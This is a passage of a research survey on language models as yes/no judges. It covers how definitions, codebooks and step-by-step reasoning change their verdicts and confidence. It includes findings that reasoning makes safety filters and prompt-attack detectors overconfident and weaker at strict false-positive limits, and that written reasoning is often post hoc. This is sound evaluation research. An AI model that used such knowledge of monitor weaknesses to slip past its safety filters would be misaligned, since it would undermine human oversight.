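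ChatGPT also answered yes too readily, though less so. Its accuracy and F1 scores suggest that adding the definition reduced the share of non-toxic comments it flagged from about 35% to 30%, while it caught nearly nine in ten of the toxic ones either way. These figures are rough estimates from averages.

Concise wording mattered more than the definition for all three models. This is odd because GPT-3 wrote the concise prompts as paraphrases of the full ones, and the researchers checked that they kept all the information. Yet the full toxicity prompts with a definition include an instruction to label a comment toxic only if it meets the definition, and two of the four concise versions omit it. This could well make the model less strict. One of the concise "definition" prompts for the tweet task contains no definitions, which may help explain why definitions made almost no difference to ChatGPT's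 accuracy on that task (61.5% with them and 61.8% without).

Definitions helped more with the news headlines, which had nine possible labels, raising ChatGPT's accuracy from 53% to 68%. PaLM2's apparent rise from 62% to 76% means little, because fewer than 1% of its outputs followed the requested format when the prompt included definitions. On film reviews, asking ChatGPT for an explanation raised the share of "neutral" labels from 20% to 54%, enough to change the conclusion of a study of public opinion.

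The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-4o. It again found that asking for scores reduced accuracy for all the models and that concise prompts could reduce accuracy on toxicity.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) ran a similar test on current models, using instructions that economists had written for human coders. In their binary task, the judge decided whether a message in an economic game was a promise or empty talk. GPT 5.4 agreed with the human coders on 73.2% of the messages with only a one-line description, and on 74.2% with the full instructions. For the other three models, agreement changed by between −4 and +3 points.

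The same kind of detail greatly improved judgements of a technical concept, the number of steps a player thinks ahead about other players' reasoning. It raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47% on one dataset and 50% on another to 81% on both. The model already had a rough definition of a promise, but it could hardly have inferred the coders' rules for the levels of reasoning.

Worked examples helped with promises, although the definition had not. Adding 21 of them to the full instructions raised GPT 5.4's score from 74.2% to 88.2%. One plausible explanation is that the model and the coders agreed on what a promise is but disagreed about which borderline cases counted, and examples can show where the boundary is more easily than a general description can.

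Çelebi and Penczynski also paraphrased the instructions by translating them into Turkish or German and back. Without examples in the prompt, this changed accuracy by less than one point for all four models. But accuracy can stay stable even when many verdicts switch, as happened with Llama on metaphor. They also kept only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which probably removed many of the borderline cases where a paraphrase could change the verdict.

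### Swapping one definition for another

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, deliberately gave models the wrong definition. They used nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and five datasets of online comments whose makers had defined toxicity or hate speech differently. Each model judged comments with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, and with definitions from elsewhere. The results are averages over models and datasets, with accuracy measured against each dataset's original labels:

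| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Share of positive verdicts, in points from the reference | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | reference | 88% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6% | −7.2 | 91% |
| Toxicity in games (GameTox) | 79.6% | +0.5 | 87% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85% |
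| Toxicity in games (CONDA) | 76.4% | +13.1 | 89% |

The two hate speech definitions require an attack on someone's identity, and the Twitter one explicitly excludes insults and swearing without such a target. The general definition covers anything rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. The models answered yes more often under the broad definitions than under the narrow ones.

They seem to have done so mainly by moving the threshold. The average AUROC was 0.868 with no definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with the wrong ones. The right definition raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% without improving how well the models separated positive from negative comments, and the wrong ones made that separation only a little worse. But Mistral-7B's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.787 with the right definition.

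Casanova and colleagues prompted each model to define toxic content and measured how similar its definition was to each dataset's. Models whose definitions were closer to a dataset's tended to do better on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The correlation remained positive when the prompt contained that dataset's definition.

Prompts with definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made without them, and 20.8% of the errors made with a stated confidence above 90%. With two classes, switching a wrong verdict always corrects it, so a model that switches easily corrects many errors and creates many others. Mistral-Small-24B, for instance, corrected up to 73.7% of its errors but also switched up to 21.0% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. Since 78% of its verdicts were initially correct, the corrections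 and new errors would almost exactly cancel out at those rates.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech, identified 14 recurring elements, such as the target and the attribute under attack, and tested how combinations of them affected three small models. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences, adding HateCheck's own definition lowered Llama-3's macro-F1 from 85% to 77% but raised that of Flan-T5, an older Google model, from 72% to 76%. Definitions made Llama-3 miss less hate speech but flag more harmless text, while Mistral flagged less harmless text with them.

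Adding a single clause often had the intended effect. When Melis and colleagues added an exception for attacks on a person's character or opinions, Mistral's errors on harmless but misleading sentences fell from 35% to 23%. But its errors on hate speech with disguised spellings, which the exception didn't address, rose from 21% to 29%. The exception apparently made Mistral stricter in general, not just about attacks on character or opinions.

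The study also tested paraphrasing by accident, because one dataset's own definition had the same elements as the researchers' basic definition in different words. Llama-3 scored 74.2% with the dataset's definition and 70.7% with the basic one, a difference as large as many of those between definitions with different content.

### When the definition contradicts the everyday word

All these definitions were close to what people ordinarily mean by toxic or hateful. Social scientists often need less familiar definitions, which they set out in codebooks for human coders to follow. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes two political datasets that use the label "protest", only one of which includes rallies in support of a person or cause. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest" will label such a rally the same way for both datasets, and so be wrong for one of them.

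Researchers tested whether Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. In one test, they added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to the document. The label should change only when both additions are present, so to pass, a model had to label the document correctly with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither. In other tests, they replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names between definitions. Both models did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the names changed. In one comparison, Mistral did better with only the category names than with the definitions included.

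*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to news reports about what one political actor does to another. Its codebook makes some unexpected distinctions. It classifies announcing a hunger strike as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as cooperation. Given only the names of the 15 categories, four open models had an average macro-F1 of 0.46. Short definitions raised it to 0.57, and examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63. When the researchers merged the categories into conflict and cooperation, the full codebook improved the score only from 0.89 to 0.91, because the category names already conveyed most of that distinction.

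Better scores did not show that the models were following the codebook's rules. Reversing the order of its entries changed 21% of the verdicts, although accuracy stayed at about 62%. When He and colleagues swapped the names between definitions, for example by giving the definition of a protest the name "MOBILIZE", the score under the full codebook fell to 0.08. Models that relied on the definitions would have kept most of their score. However, the instructions and some definitions still contained the old names, so the models also received contradictory guidance. With meaningless names the score was 0.52, which suggests that the models can use definitions when the names have no familiar meaning that conflicts with them.

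The models in both studies had at most 12 billion parameters. GPT 5.4's success with levels of reasoning shows that a strong model can learn an unfamiliar concept from its prompt, but that concept had no competing everyday meaning. Training can also help. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it on labelled examples from the Pakistan dataset.

### Is a verdict under another definition an error?

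Many of these "errors" may be correct answers to a different question. Suppose labellers mark 100 of 1,000 comments as rude, and 30 of those are also hateful. A judge given a definition of hate speech flags those 30 and no others. It has made no mistakes under that definition, but against the rudeness labels its accuracy is 93% and its true positive rate is only 30%. A judge asked to flag rude comments could get the same scores by missing 70 of them.

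The objection is sound, and it applies to much of the research on hate speech. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) warns that the same label can mean different things in different datasets, which makes models harder to compare. The objection also affects how to interpret the results with swapped definitions. Confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the models had, which Casanova and colleagues describe as a calibration failure. But they also suggest that the models were reporting their confidence in following the instructions they had, in which case it had no reason to fall. A model can be quite certain that a comment isn't hate speech, even if the user should have asked whether it was rude.

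The Fox News definition of hate speech gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions. This may be because the labellers did not apply the official wording exactly, or because the Fox News definition was easier for the model to apply.

But the objection doesn't account for every result. When Atreja and colleagues gave the models the definition that the human labellers had received, two of the three agreed with the labels less often. Reversing the order of a codebook doesn't change any question, so when a verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, though hardly any definition would count such sentences as hateful.

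Ideally, researchers would check whether a judge has followed a new definition by having people relabel the items under it, but they can find some mistakes without any labels. The GameTox definition lists identity-based hate as one of several kinds of toxicity, so anything that is hate speech under the Twitter definition should also be toxic under GameTox's. If a judge calls a comment hateful under the Twitter definition but not toxic under GameTox's, at least one of those judgements is wrong.

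## Does reasoning before the verdict make it more accurate?

An instruction to reason gives the model more text on which to base its verdict but, unlike a new definition, does not change the question it has to answer.

Kojima and colleagues obtained the reasoning and the verdict in two stages. First they gave the model a question followed by "Let's think step by step" and let it write out its reasoning. Then they gave it the question and that reasoning, followed by the start of a sentence announcing the answer, and took the verdict from the model's completion. The direct version skipped the first stage.

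One of their yes/no tasks shows how much the first stage can help. A coin starts heads up, four people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, was right 91% of the time when it reasoned first, but at best 54% of the time when it answered directly, which is hardly better than guessing.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so to answer directly it must work out the coin's final state before it writes anything. If it instead writes "Ann flips it: tails. Ben leaves it: tails. Carla flips it: heads. Dev flips it: tails," each step requires only the previous state and one new fact. The text stores the partial results, and the model can take its verdict from the last one.

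It is less obvious what the model should store when it judges whether a comment is rude. If the verdict rests on a single overall impression, the reasoning may only describe an impression the model would have acted on anyway. The model may also be applying a shallow rule, such as "comments with swear words are toxic", and writing the rule out doesn't improve it. As with the router questions, there may be sensible arguments for either verdict.

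Kojima and colleagues also tested StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. The paper that introduced the dataset has one of these questions as its title, "Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?", which takes a rough date for Aristotle and another for the laptop. They tried two endings for the prompt that collects the answer, one adapted to the answer format and one that was simply "The answer is":

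| | Direct, adapted ending | Direct, "The answer is" | Reasoning first, better ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% |

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 13% almost certainly means that most of the replies contained no usable verdict. Compared with the better direct prompt, reasoning adds half a point on StrategyQA and 38 points on coin flips. Comparing only the first and last columns would make the gain on StrategyQA look like 42 points.

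### Mathematics, logic and everything else

Reasoning prompts were soon used for many tasks besides puzzles of this kind. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, examined whether they help across that wider range. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. In mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, reasoning raised the average score from 45.5 to 56.9. In all other categories together, which included text classification tasks such as detecting hate speech, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point gain as a success, because reasoning uses more computation. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation without reasoning, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

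They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. None of the prompts behind these averages contained worked examples:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Factual knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Reading and informal reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% |
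| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Some of the apparent gain on factual knowledge was a gain on mathematics. On the MMLU exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement from reasoning first came from cases where an equals sign appeared in the question or the reply.

The commonsense category contains five datasets, and only StrategyQA asks for a true-or-false verdict. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 68.7% to 73.0%. Accuracy on the other four datasets combined did not rise, so StrategyQA accounts for the whole commonsense gain. This makes sense because its questions were designed to need several steps.

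The weaker models gained most from reasoning. The seven that scored below 70% on StrategyQA with direct answers improved by an average of 7.7 points, while the seven that scored above 70% improved by an average of 1.0 point. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning. Perhaps the stronger models could already combine two familiar facts without writing them down. Part of the weaker models' gain may again come from format, since Llama 2-7B got only 31% of these true-or-false questions right with direct answers, well below chance.

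A task can be hard even if the verdict is short. In FOLIO, another dataset in the experiment, the model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a set of statements. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FOLIO from 63% to 80%, although it lowered the same model's accuracy on StrategyQA by a point. Reasoning probably also helps a grader that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" about a long calculation, because the grader must follow the calculation before judging it.

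To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Sprague and colleagues separated making a plan from carrying it out. They had models write solutions to school mathematics problems as short programs, then either give the program's result immediately or work through the program line by line. For many models and datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and running the same program in a Python interpreter usually did better still. If reasoning helps because it lets the model work through steps, it should do little for judgements with no intermediate results to keep track of.

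### Judgements that rest on an impression

Reasoning before the verdict seems to make models less accurate at detecting sarcasm. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *SarcasmBench*, had eleven language models label posts from six datasets as sarcastic or not. They compared direct answers without examples, direct answers after a few labelled examples, and reasoning after a few examples. Direct answers with examples did best, by an average of 4.5% over the other two methods. Zhang and colleagues explain that people recognise sarcasm intuitively and as a whole, so step-by-step logic doesn't suit it.

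The result is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. The 4.5% combines the advantage over reasoning with the advantage over prompts that had no examples, and only the first concerns reasoning. The measure used to rank prompts, the F1 score for the "sarcastic" class, also favours prompts that often produce a yes. On an evenly split dataset, a program that labelled every post sarcastic would score 67.

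On one set of debate posts, about half of them sarcastic, Llama 3-8B had an F1 score of 67 when it answered directly without examples. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 98% of the sarcastic posts and about 93% of the others. With two examples in the prompt, it flagged 25% of the sarcastic posts and about 12% of the others, and its F1 fell to 36. d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of post, was about 0.5 both times, so it separated them about equally badly. The examples nearly halved F1 just by making the model less likely to call any post sarcastic. A request for reasoning could raise or lower F1 in the same way without changing how well the model detects sarcasm.

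Two of the same researchers took part in a more direct test, *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced two methods that proceed in steps and two that do not. In the simplest, called the chain of contradiction, the model identifies the surface sentiment of a sentence, then its true intention, and finally decides whether the two match. In "I like to be reprimanded", an example from *SarcasmBench*, the word "like" makes the surface sentiment positive, but hardly anyone enjoys a reprimand, so the mismatch suggests sarcasm. In the other stepwise method, the model chooses which of ten cues to examine next, such as punctuation, topic or emotional words, until it is confident enough to answer.

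With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stepwise methods beat the best existing prompt by 3.5%, and the chain of contradiction did far better than ordinary chain-of-thought. So strong models can detect sarcasm in steps if the steps are suitable. But the last step also includes the rule that a mismatch probably means sarcasm, which amounts to a definition. The researchers did not give the same rule to a model that answered directly, so their results don't separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the definition.

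The two smaller models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, did best with one of the methods that has no fixed order of steps. It merges the model's internal representations of linguistic, contextual and emotional cues, and it improved the average F1 score by 30% and 58% respectively over the best existing prompt for each model. But this method requires training on labelled posts and the prompts it beat do not, so its success is weak evidence about whether steps are harmful. Better evidence comes from the three existing prompts for Qwen 2-7B, where the direct answer beat both ordinary chain-of-thought and a version that explores several lines of reasoning.

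In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) asked models which of seven groups of emotions a post expressed, or which of six moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, it raised. A post could have several labels, so each task was in effect several yes/no decisions. All the prompts contained labelled examples, and the chain-of-thought prompts added reasoning that an expert had written for each example.

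The reasoning did not improve results on the moral labels. On emotions, it greatly helped the smallest model but hardly helped the best ones. Each test had only 100 posts, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, though not one as large as those in mathematics.

A further test suggests why the larger models gained so little. Chochlakis and colleagues scrambled the examples by pairing each post with reasoning and labels from other posts. If a model learns how to judge from its examples, scrambling them should change its verdicts considerably. But the larger models' verdicts under the normal prompt were closer to their verdicts under the scrambled prompt than to the human labels. These models seem to have relied on an existing way of judging emotion and morality, whatever the examples contained.

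The models' reasoning still read well. Human reviewers found GPT-4o mini's reasoning about emotions relevant and plausible for 95% of posts under the normal prompt and 89% under the scrambled one. But the models routinely missed sarcasm and then argued sensibly from the post's literal meaning, so careful reasoning could not correct the initial misreading.

### When the model reasons by default

All of these models came out before 2025, and none had a separate reasoning mode that the experimenters could switch off, so the prompt determined whether reasoning came before the verdict. A reasoning model may reason before even a one-word reply, so researchers who want a direct answer have to turn off the reasoning mode in the settings, though this doesn't always work.

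Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested how well six current models stop reasoning when told to. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The questions came from two yes/no datasets, two multiple-choice exams and two sets of mathematics problems with open answers. The researchers ran each model with reasoning on and with it off, or at "minimal" for Gemini, which had no off setting. They then kept it off and added an instruction to think step by step, to give at most a short lead-in, or to answer without any reasoning. In a sixth condition, used with four of the models, they wrote the beginning of the reply so that the model had to continue with the answer.

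Another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the text before each answer contained a real step of inference, such as a calculation or a comparison. A phrase like "The answer is" did not count. On a sample of 600 replies, its decisions agreed with those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. The share of replies that contained visible reasoning was:

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
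| Reasoning mode off | 5% | 46% | 99.7% |
| Mode off, and told not to reason | 0.1% | 5% | 62% |

These figures cover only text that the researchers could see. A commercial model may also reason in a hidden channel.

The low rate for yes/no questions is partly due to the questions themselves, which require little calculation in both datasets. Lei and colleagues also rewrote exam questions with numerical answers so that Qwen3-32B only had to say whether a proposed answer was right. With the reasoning mode off, 37% of its replies still contained worked steps, compared with 87% when it had to choose among the original options. So a model checking mathematical answers may well reason before saying yes or no even with the reasoning mode off.

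The opposite instruction can also fail. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 still gave mostly bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions when told to think step by step. If an experiment found no difference in this model's accuracy between the two prompts, the most likely explanation would be that the model had answered directly both times.

The Qwen3 models offer a clean comparison of accuracy on yes/no questions. The BoolQ dataset pairs each question with a passage that usually contains the answer, while StrategyQA leaves the model to find and combine the facts:

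| | Mode off | Off, told to think step by step | Mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Qwen3-4B | 85.9% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-235B | 90.4% | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-32B | 71.3% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-235B | 75.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% |

Reasoning before the verdict raises accuracy by 7 to 10 points on StrategyQA but makes almost no difference on BoolQ, where it may slightly lower accuracy for the largest model. Both datasets require the same one-word verdict, so the difference in benefit must come from the work needed to reach that verdict.

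The StrategyQA results also qualify the 2024 finding by Sprague and colleagues that the stronger models gained almost nothing when asked to reason. Telling the Qwen3 models to think step by step adds 3.5 to 5.4 points, close to the average gain of 4.3 points in the older experiment. For the two larger models, the reasoning mode adds more than twice as much as that instruction. The Qwen3 developers trained the models to use this mode, and the training apparently makes reasoning more useful on such questions than a prompt alone does. Comparing only the two prompts, with the mode off, would underestimate how much these models can gain from reasoning.

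When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply so that the verdict had to come first, the four models' average measured accuracy on yes/no questions fell to 75%, from 84% with the mode off. Once both conditions had the same mix of questions, nearly all of the loss came from DeepSeek, and no Qwen3 model lost as much as half a percentage point. DeepSeek's accuracy dropped to 56%, but 28% of its replies had no usable answer where the scoring program looked for one. In one of these, DeepSeek left the answer box empty and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state", which the program counted as wrong.

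Some replies gave the reasoning only after the verdict. When asked whether a crab could stretch out fully on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B first answered "yes" in one reply, then compared the crab's leg span with the size of the mattress and corrected its answer to "no". The program scored the first answer.

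## What does reasoning do to confidence and to the kind of error?

Even where reasoning hardly changes accuracy, as on BoolQ, it can change how sure a model appears and which errors it makes. When a model answers directly, p(yes) depends only on the prompt, but after reasoning, it also depends on what the model has just written, which usually includes an argument for one of the answers.

Suppose that in 60% of runs the model argues that the two router questions are the same and ends with a p(yes) of 0.99. In the other 40% it argues that they differ and ends with 0.01. Its overall chance of saying yes is

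> 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

but no single run shows a probability anywhere near 0.6. The doubt now lies in which argument the model happens to write, and a program that reads only the final token will record near certainty either way.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They measured how well token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.50 when it answered directly and 0.14 when it reasoned first. They then replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recalculated the probability of the same answer, which raised the score to 0.48. Replacing the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21, so most of the drop came from the model having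 already written its answer down.

If the uncertainty comes from which argument the model chooses, running the model several times should reveal it. Welch and colleagues drew ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. Reasoning raised this measure's score from 0.35 to 0.68 on mathematical questions about images, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.26 on naming pet breeds, so agreement between runs isn't always a good measure of confidence.

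A model may follow its written reasoning even when it didn't need that reasoning to reach an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that removing the reasoning before the final answer changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests the models often had an answer before they began to reason. Yet when the researchers inserted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task that involved spotting anachronisms.

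Reasoning by another model can have a similar effect. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without the reasoning behind them. Based on the published counts for one dataset, the judge accepted 76% of right answers and 57% of wrong answers without the reasoning, and 99% and 91% with it.

### When false alarms must be rare

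The loss of doubt matters most to people who need a strict threshold. A safety filter that blocks 10% of harmless requests would drive users away, so its operator may want a false positive rate of 1% or less. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning affects judges under that limit. In one task, the judges decided whether a user's request or a model's reply was unsafe. In the other, they decided whether an answer contained hallucinations, meaning claims not supported by the accompanying source text.

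They tested ordinary chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and models fine-tuned for each job. For a direct answer, they wrote the start of the model's reply and compared the probabilities of the two labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". In the other condition, they read the same two probabilities after the model had finished reasoning. They switched off reasoning in the reasoning models by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would normally go.

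The table gives averages over nine safety test sets or six hallucination test sets. The last column is the share of unsafe or hallucinated items that the judge finds when the threshold allows at most 1% false positives:

| Model and job | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | AUROC, direct → reasoning | Found at 1% false positives, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 40.0% → 13.8% |
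| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 0.87 → 0.86 | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% → 85.8% | 0.89 → 0.92 | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| Lynx-8B (fine-tuned), hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 0.84 → 0.88 | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B (fine-tuned), hallucination | 76.4% → 86.5% | 0.89 → 0.89 | 56.0% → 52.7% |

In every row, reasoning raised accuracy but lowered the share found under the strict limit. The fine-tuned safety classifier's higher accuracy came with many false alarms. At the default threshold of 0.5, it found 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones.

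In the first row, accuracy rose but AUROC fell. Reasoning therefore put more items on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold, but it did not help this classifier separate safe from unsafe items overall. On OpenAI's moderation test set, for example, reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.92. A better threshold for the direct judge could have produced much of the same gain in accuracy. In hallucination detection, QwQ-32B and Lynx-8B separated the items better overall after reasoning, but did worse at strict thresholds.

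Chegini and colleagues blame the losses on polarisation. After reasoning, most probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether or not the verdict was right. The harm comes from safe items that the model wrongly judges unsafe after reasoning, which then receive some of the highest scores. Stretching all the scores towards 0 and 1 would do no harm by itself, because it leaves their order unchanged, and only the order determines how many unsafe items a judge finds at a given false positive rate.

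On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests to a chatbot, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning found 88.4% of toxic requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones at the default threshold. When the threshold was raised until the false positive rate fell to 1%, it found only 27% of toxic requests, compared with 63% for the direct version at the same rate. If its scores were unrelated to which flags were correct, the higher threshold would have removed correct and incorrect flags in equal proportion and left it finding about 13% of toxic requests, so the scores still contained some information.

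To see when the confidence appears, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after every token, asked for the label, and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat request, Llama-3-8B's probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over all of a model's false positives also rose steadily during the reasoning. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because false positives are by definition items with a final verdict of "unsafe", so their final probabilities had to be above 50%.

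Reasoning also removed many false alarms. Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning called 1,095 safe items unsafe when it answered directly. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these errors and introduced only 63 new false alarms. But its average accuracy on the safety sets fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, probably because it also missed more unsafe items. So reasoning partly shifted this model towards answering "safe", and the false alarms that remained tended to be confident.

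The main exception was CovidQA, a set of questions about medical research on Covid-19. With reasoning, QwQ-32B found 70.6% of the hallucinated answers at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 26.6% without it. Even at the default threshold, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers when it reasoned, so there were few confident errors to exclude in reaching the 1% rate. K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 also did much better on CovidQA with reasoning, but Lynx-8B did worse.

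### Getting some of the doubt back

Chegini and colleagues' simplest remedy is to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities. A safe item that scores 9% directly and 99% after reasoning averages 54%, while an unsafe item that scores 80% and 99% averages about 90%, so a strict threshold can separate them again. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's share to 79.2%, better than either method alone. Their results include exceptions to their claim that averaging consistently matches or beats the better method. On the safety sets, Qwen2.5-32B found 36.1% of unsafe items directly, 24.1% with reasoning and 33.0% with the average, although its accuracy was highest with the average, at 82.2%. Averaging also takes slightly more computation than reasoning alone, since the judge has to process every item twice.

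The researchers also tried an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the model was at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning and a required certainty of 90%, the share of toxic ToxicChat requests found at the 1% limit on false positives rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Making a judge stricter can't by itself change this share, because the researchers set the threshold afterwards to give the same false positive rate. The instruction must therefore have improved how the scores ranked the requests, perhaps because the models weighed their uncertainty while reasoning. Direct answers gained less from the instruction but generally remained better.

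Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. In a separate test on the safety sets, QwQ-32B gave a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability of the label's token in the same replies. The share of unsafe items found at a false positive rate of 1% was:

| | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
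| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning made the token probabilities less useful and the stated confidence more useful, but the token probabilities of direct answers still gave the best result. Asking for a confidence figure may itself have helped the reasoning. Under the plain prompt, the token probabilities after reasoning had found only 8.1%.

Stated confidence did badly mainly because of ties. It ranked the items much as token probabilities did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for direct answers and 0.81 after reasoning. But models tend to repeat a few numbers when they write their confidence. If 2% of safe items share the highest score, any threshold that flags one flags them all, so the judge can't flag anything without breaking the 1% limit. On XSTest, which tests whether a judge mistakes harmless text for harmful, token probabilities from direct answers found 94.9% of unsafe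 items and stated confidence found none. The zero overstates the problem, because in the 2% example, flagging a random half of the tied items would meet the limit and still catch some unsafe ones.

### Do newer models behave in the same way?

Chegini and colleagues used open models released in 2024 and 2025. *The Cost of Reasoning* extends the finding to the newer Qwen3-VL and to Gemma 3 and InternVL3, but not to yes/no verdicts under a strict limit on false positives.

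Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested whether uncertainty in the answer's token probabilities could separate false yeses from true ones, using 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The AUROC was 0.90 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, and 0.49, about chance, for the reasoning version of the same model. GLM-4.1V-9B, a reasoning model from another developer, scored 0.72, so reasoning does not always destroy the signal. Singal attributes the difference between models to their training. Training may also explain part of the gap between the two Qwen models, since their developers trained them separately. The results rest on only 34 to 51 false yeses per model.

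The Qwen reasoning model also made a different kind of error. It gave no clear verdict on 22% of the questions, more often when the object was absent (31%) than when it was present (13%). If these count as errors, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 87% for the direct model. It was right on 91% of the questions it answered.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two safety filters trained from the same small Llama model, one that reasons before labelling and one that only labels. Both averaged an F1 score of 81.4, so reasoning made no difference to that measure. At a false positive rate of 1%, a different classifier that never reasons found 44.8% of harmful items, while an existing filter that reasons found 10.1%. This resembles Chegini and colleagues' result, but these two filters also differ in size and architecture, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

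Na also sampled the reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, which changed the outcome for only 5% of inputs. The filter probably makes more errors than that. If so, many of them would recur in every run, and agreement between runs would not reveal them.

The closest evidence on closed commercial models comes from a test of how well they detect prompts that try to manipulate an AI system. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models with and without reasoning. It allowed Gemini and Claude 1,024 tokens of reasoning and set GPT's reasoning effort to low. Every model had a higher F1 score without reasoning, though longer reasoning might have helped. The comparison used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it can't show whether reasoning made errors more confident.

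### Scores with no spread

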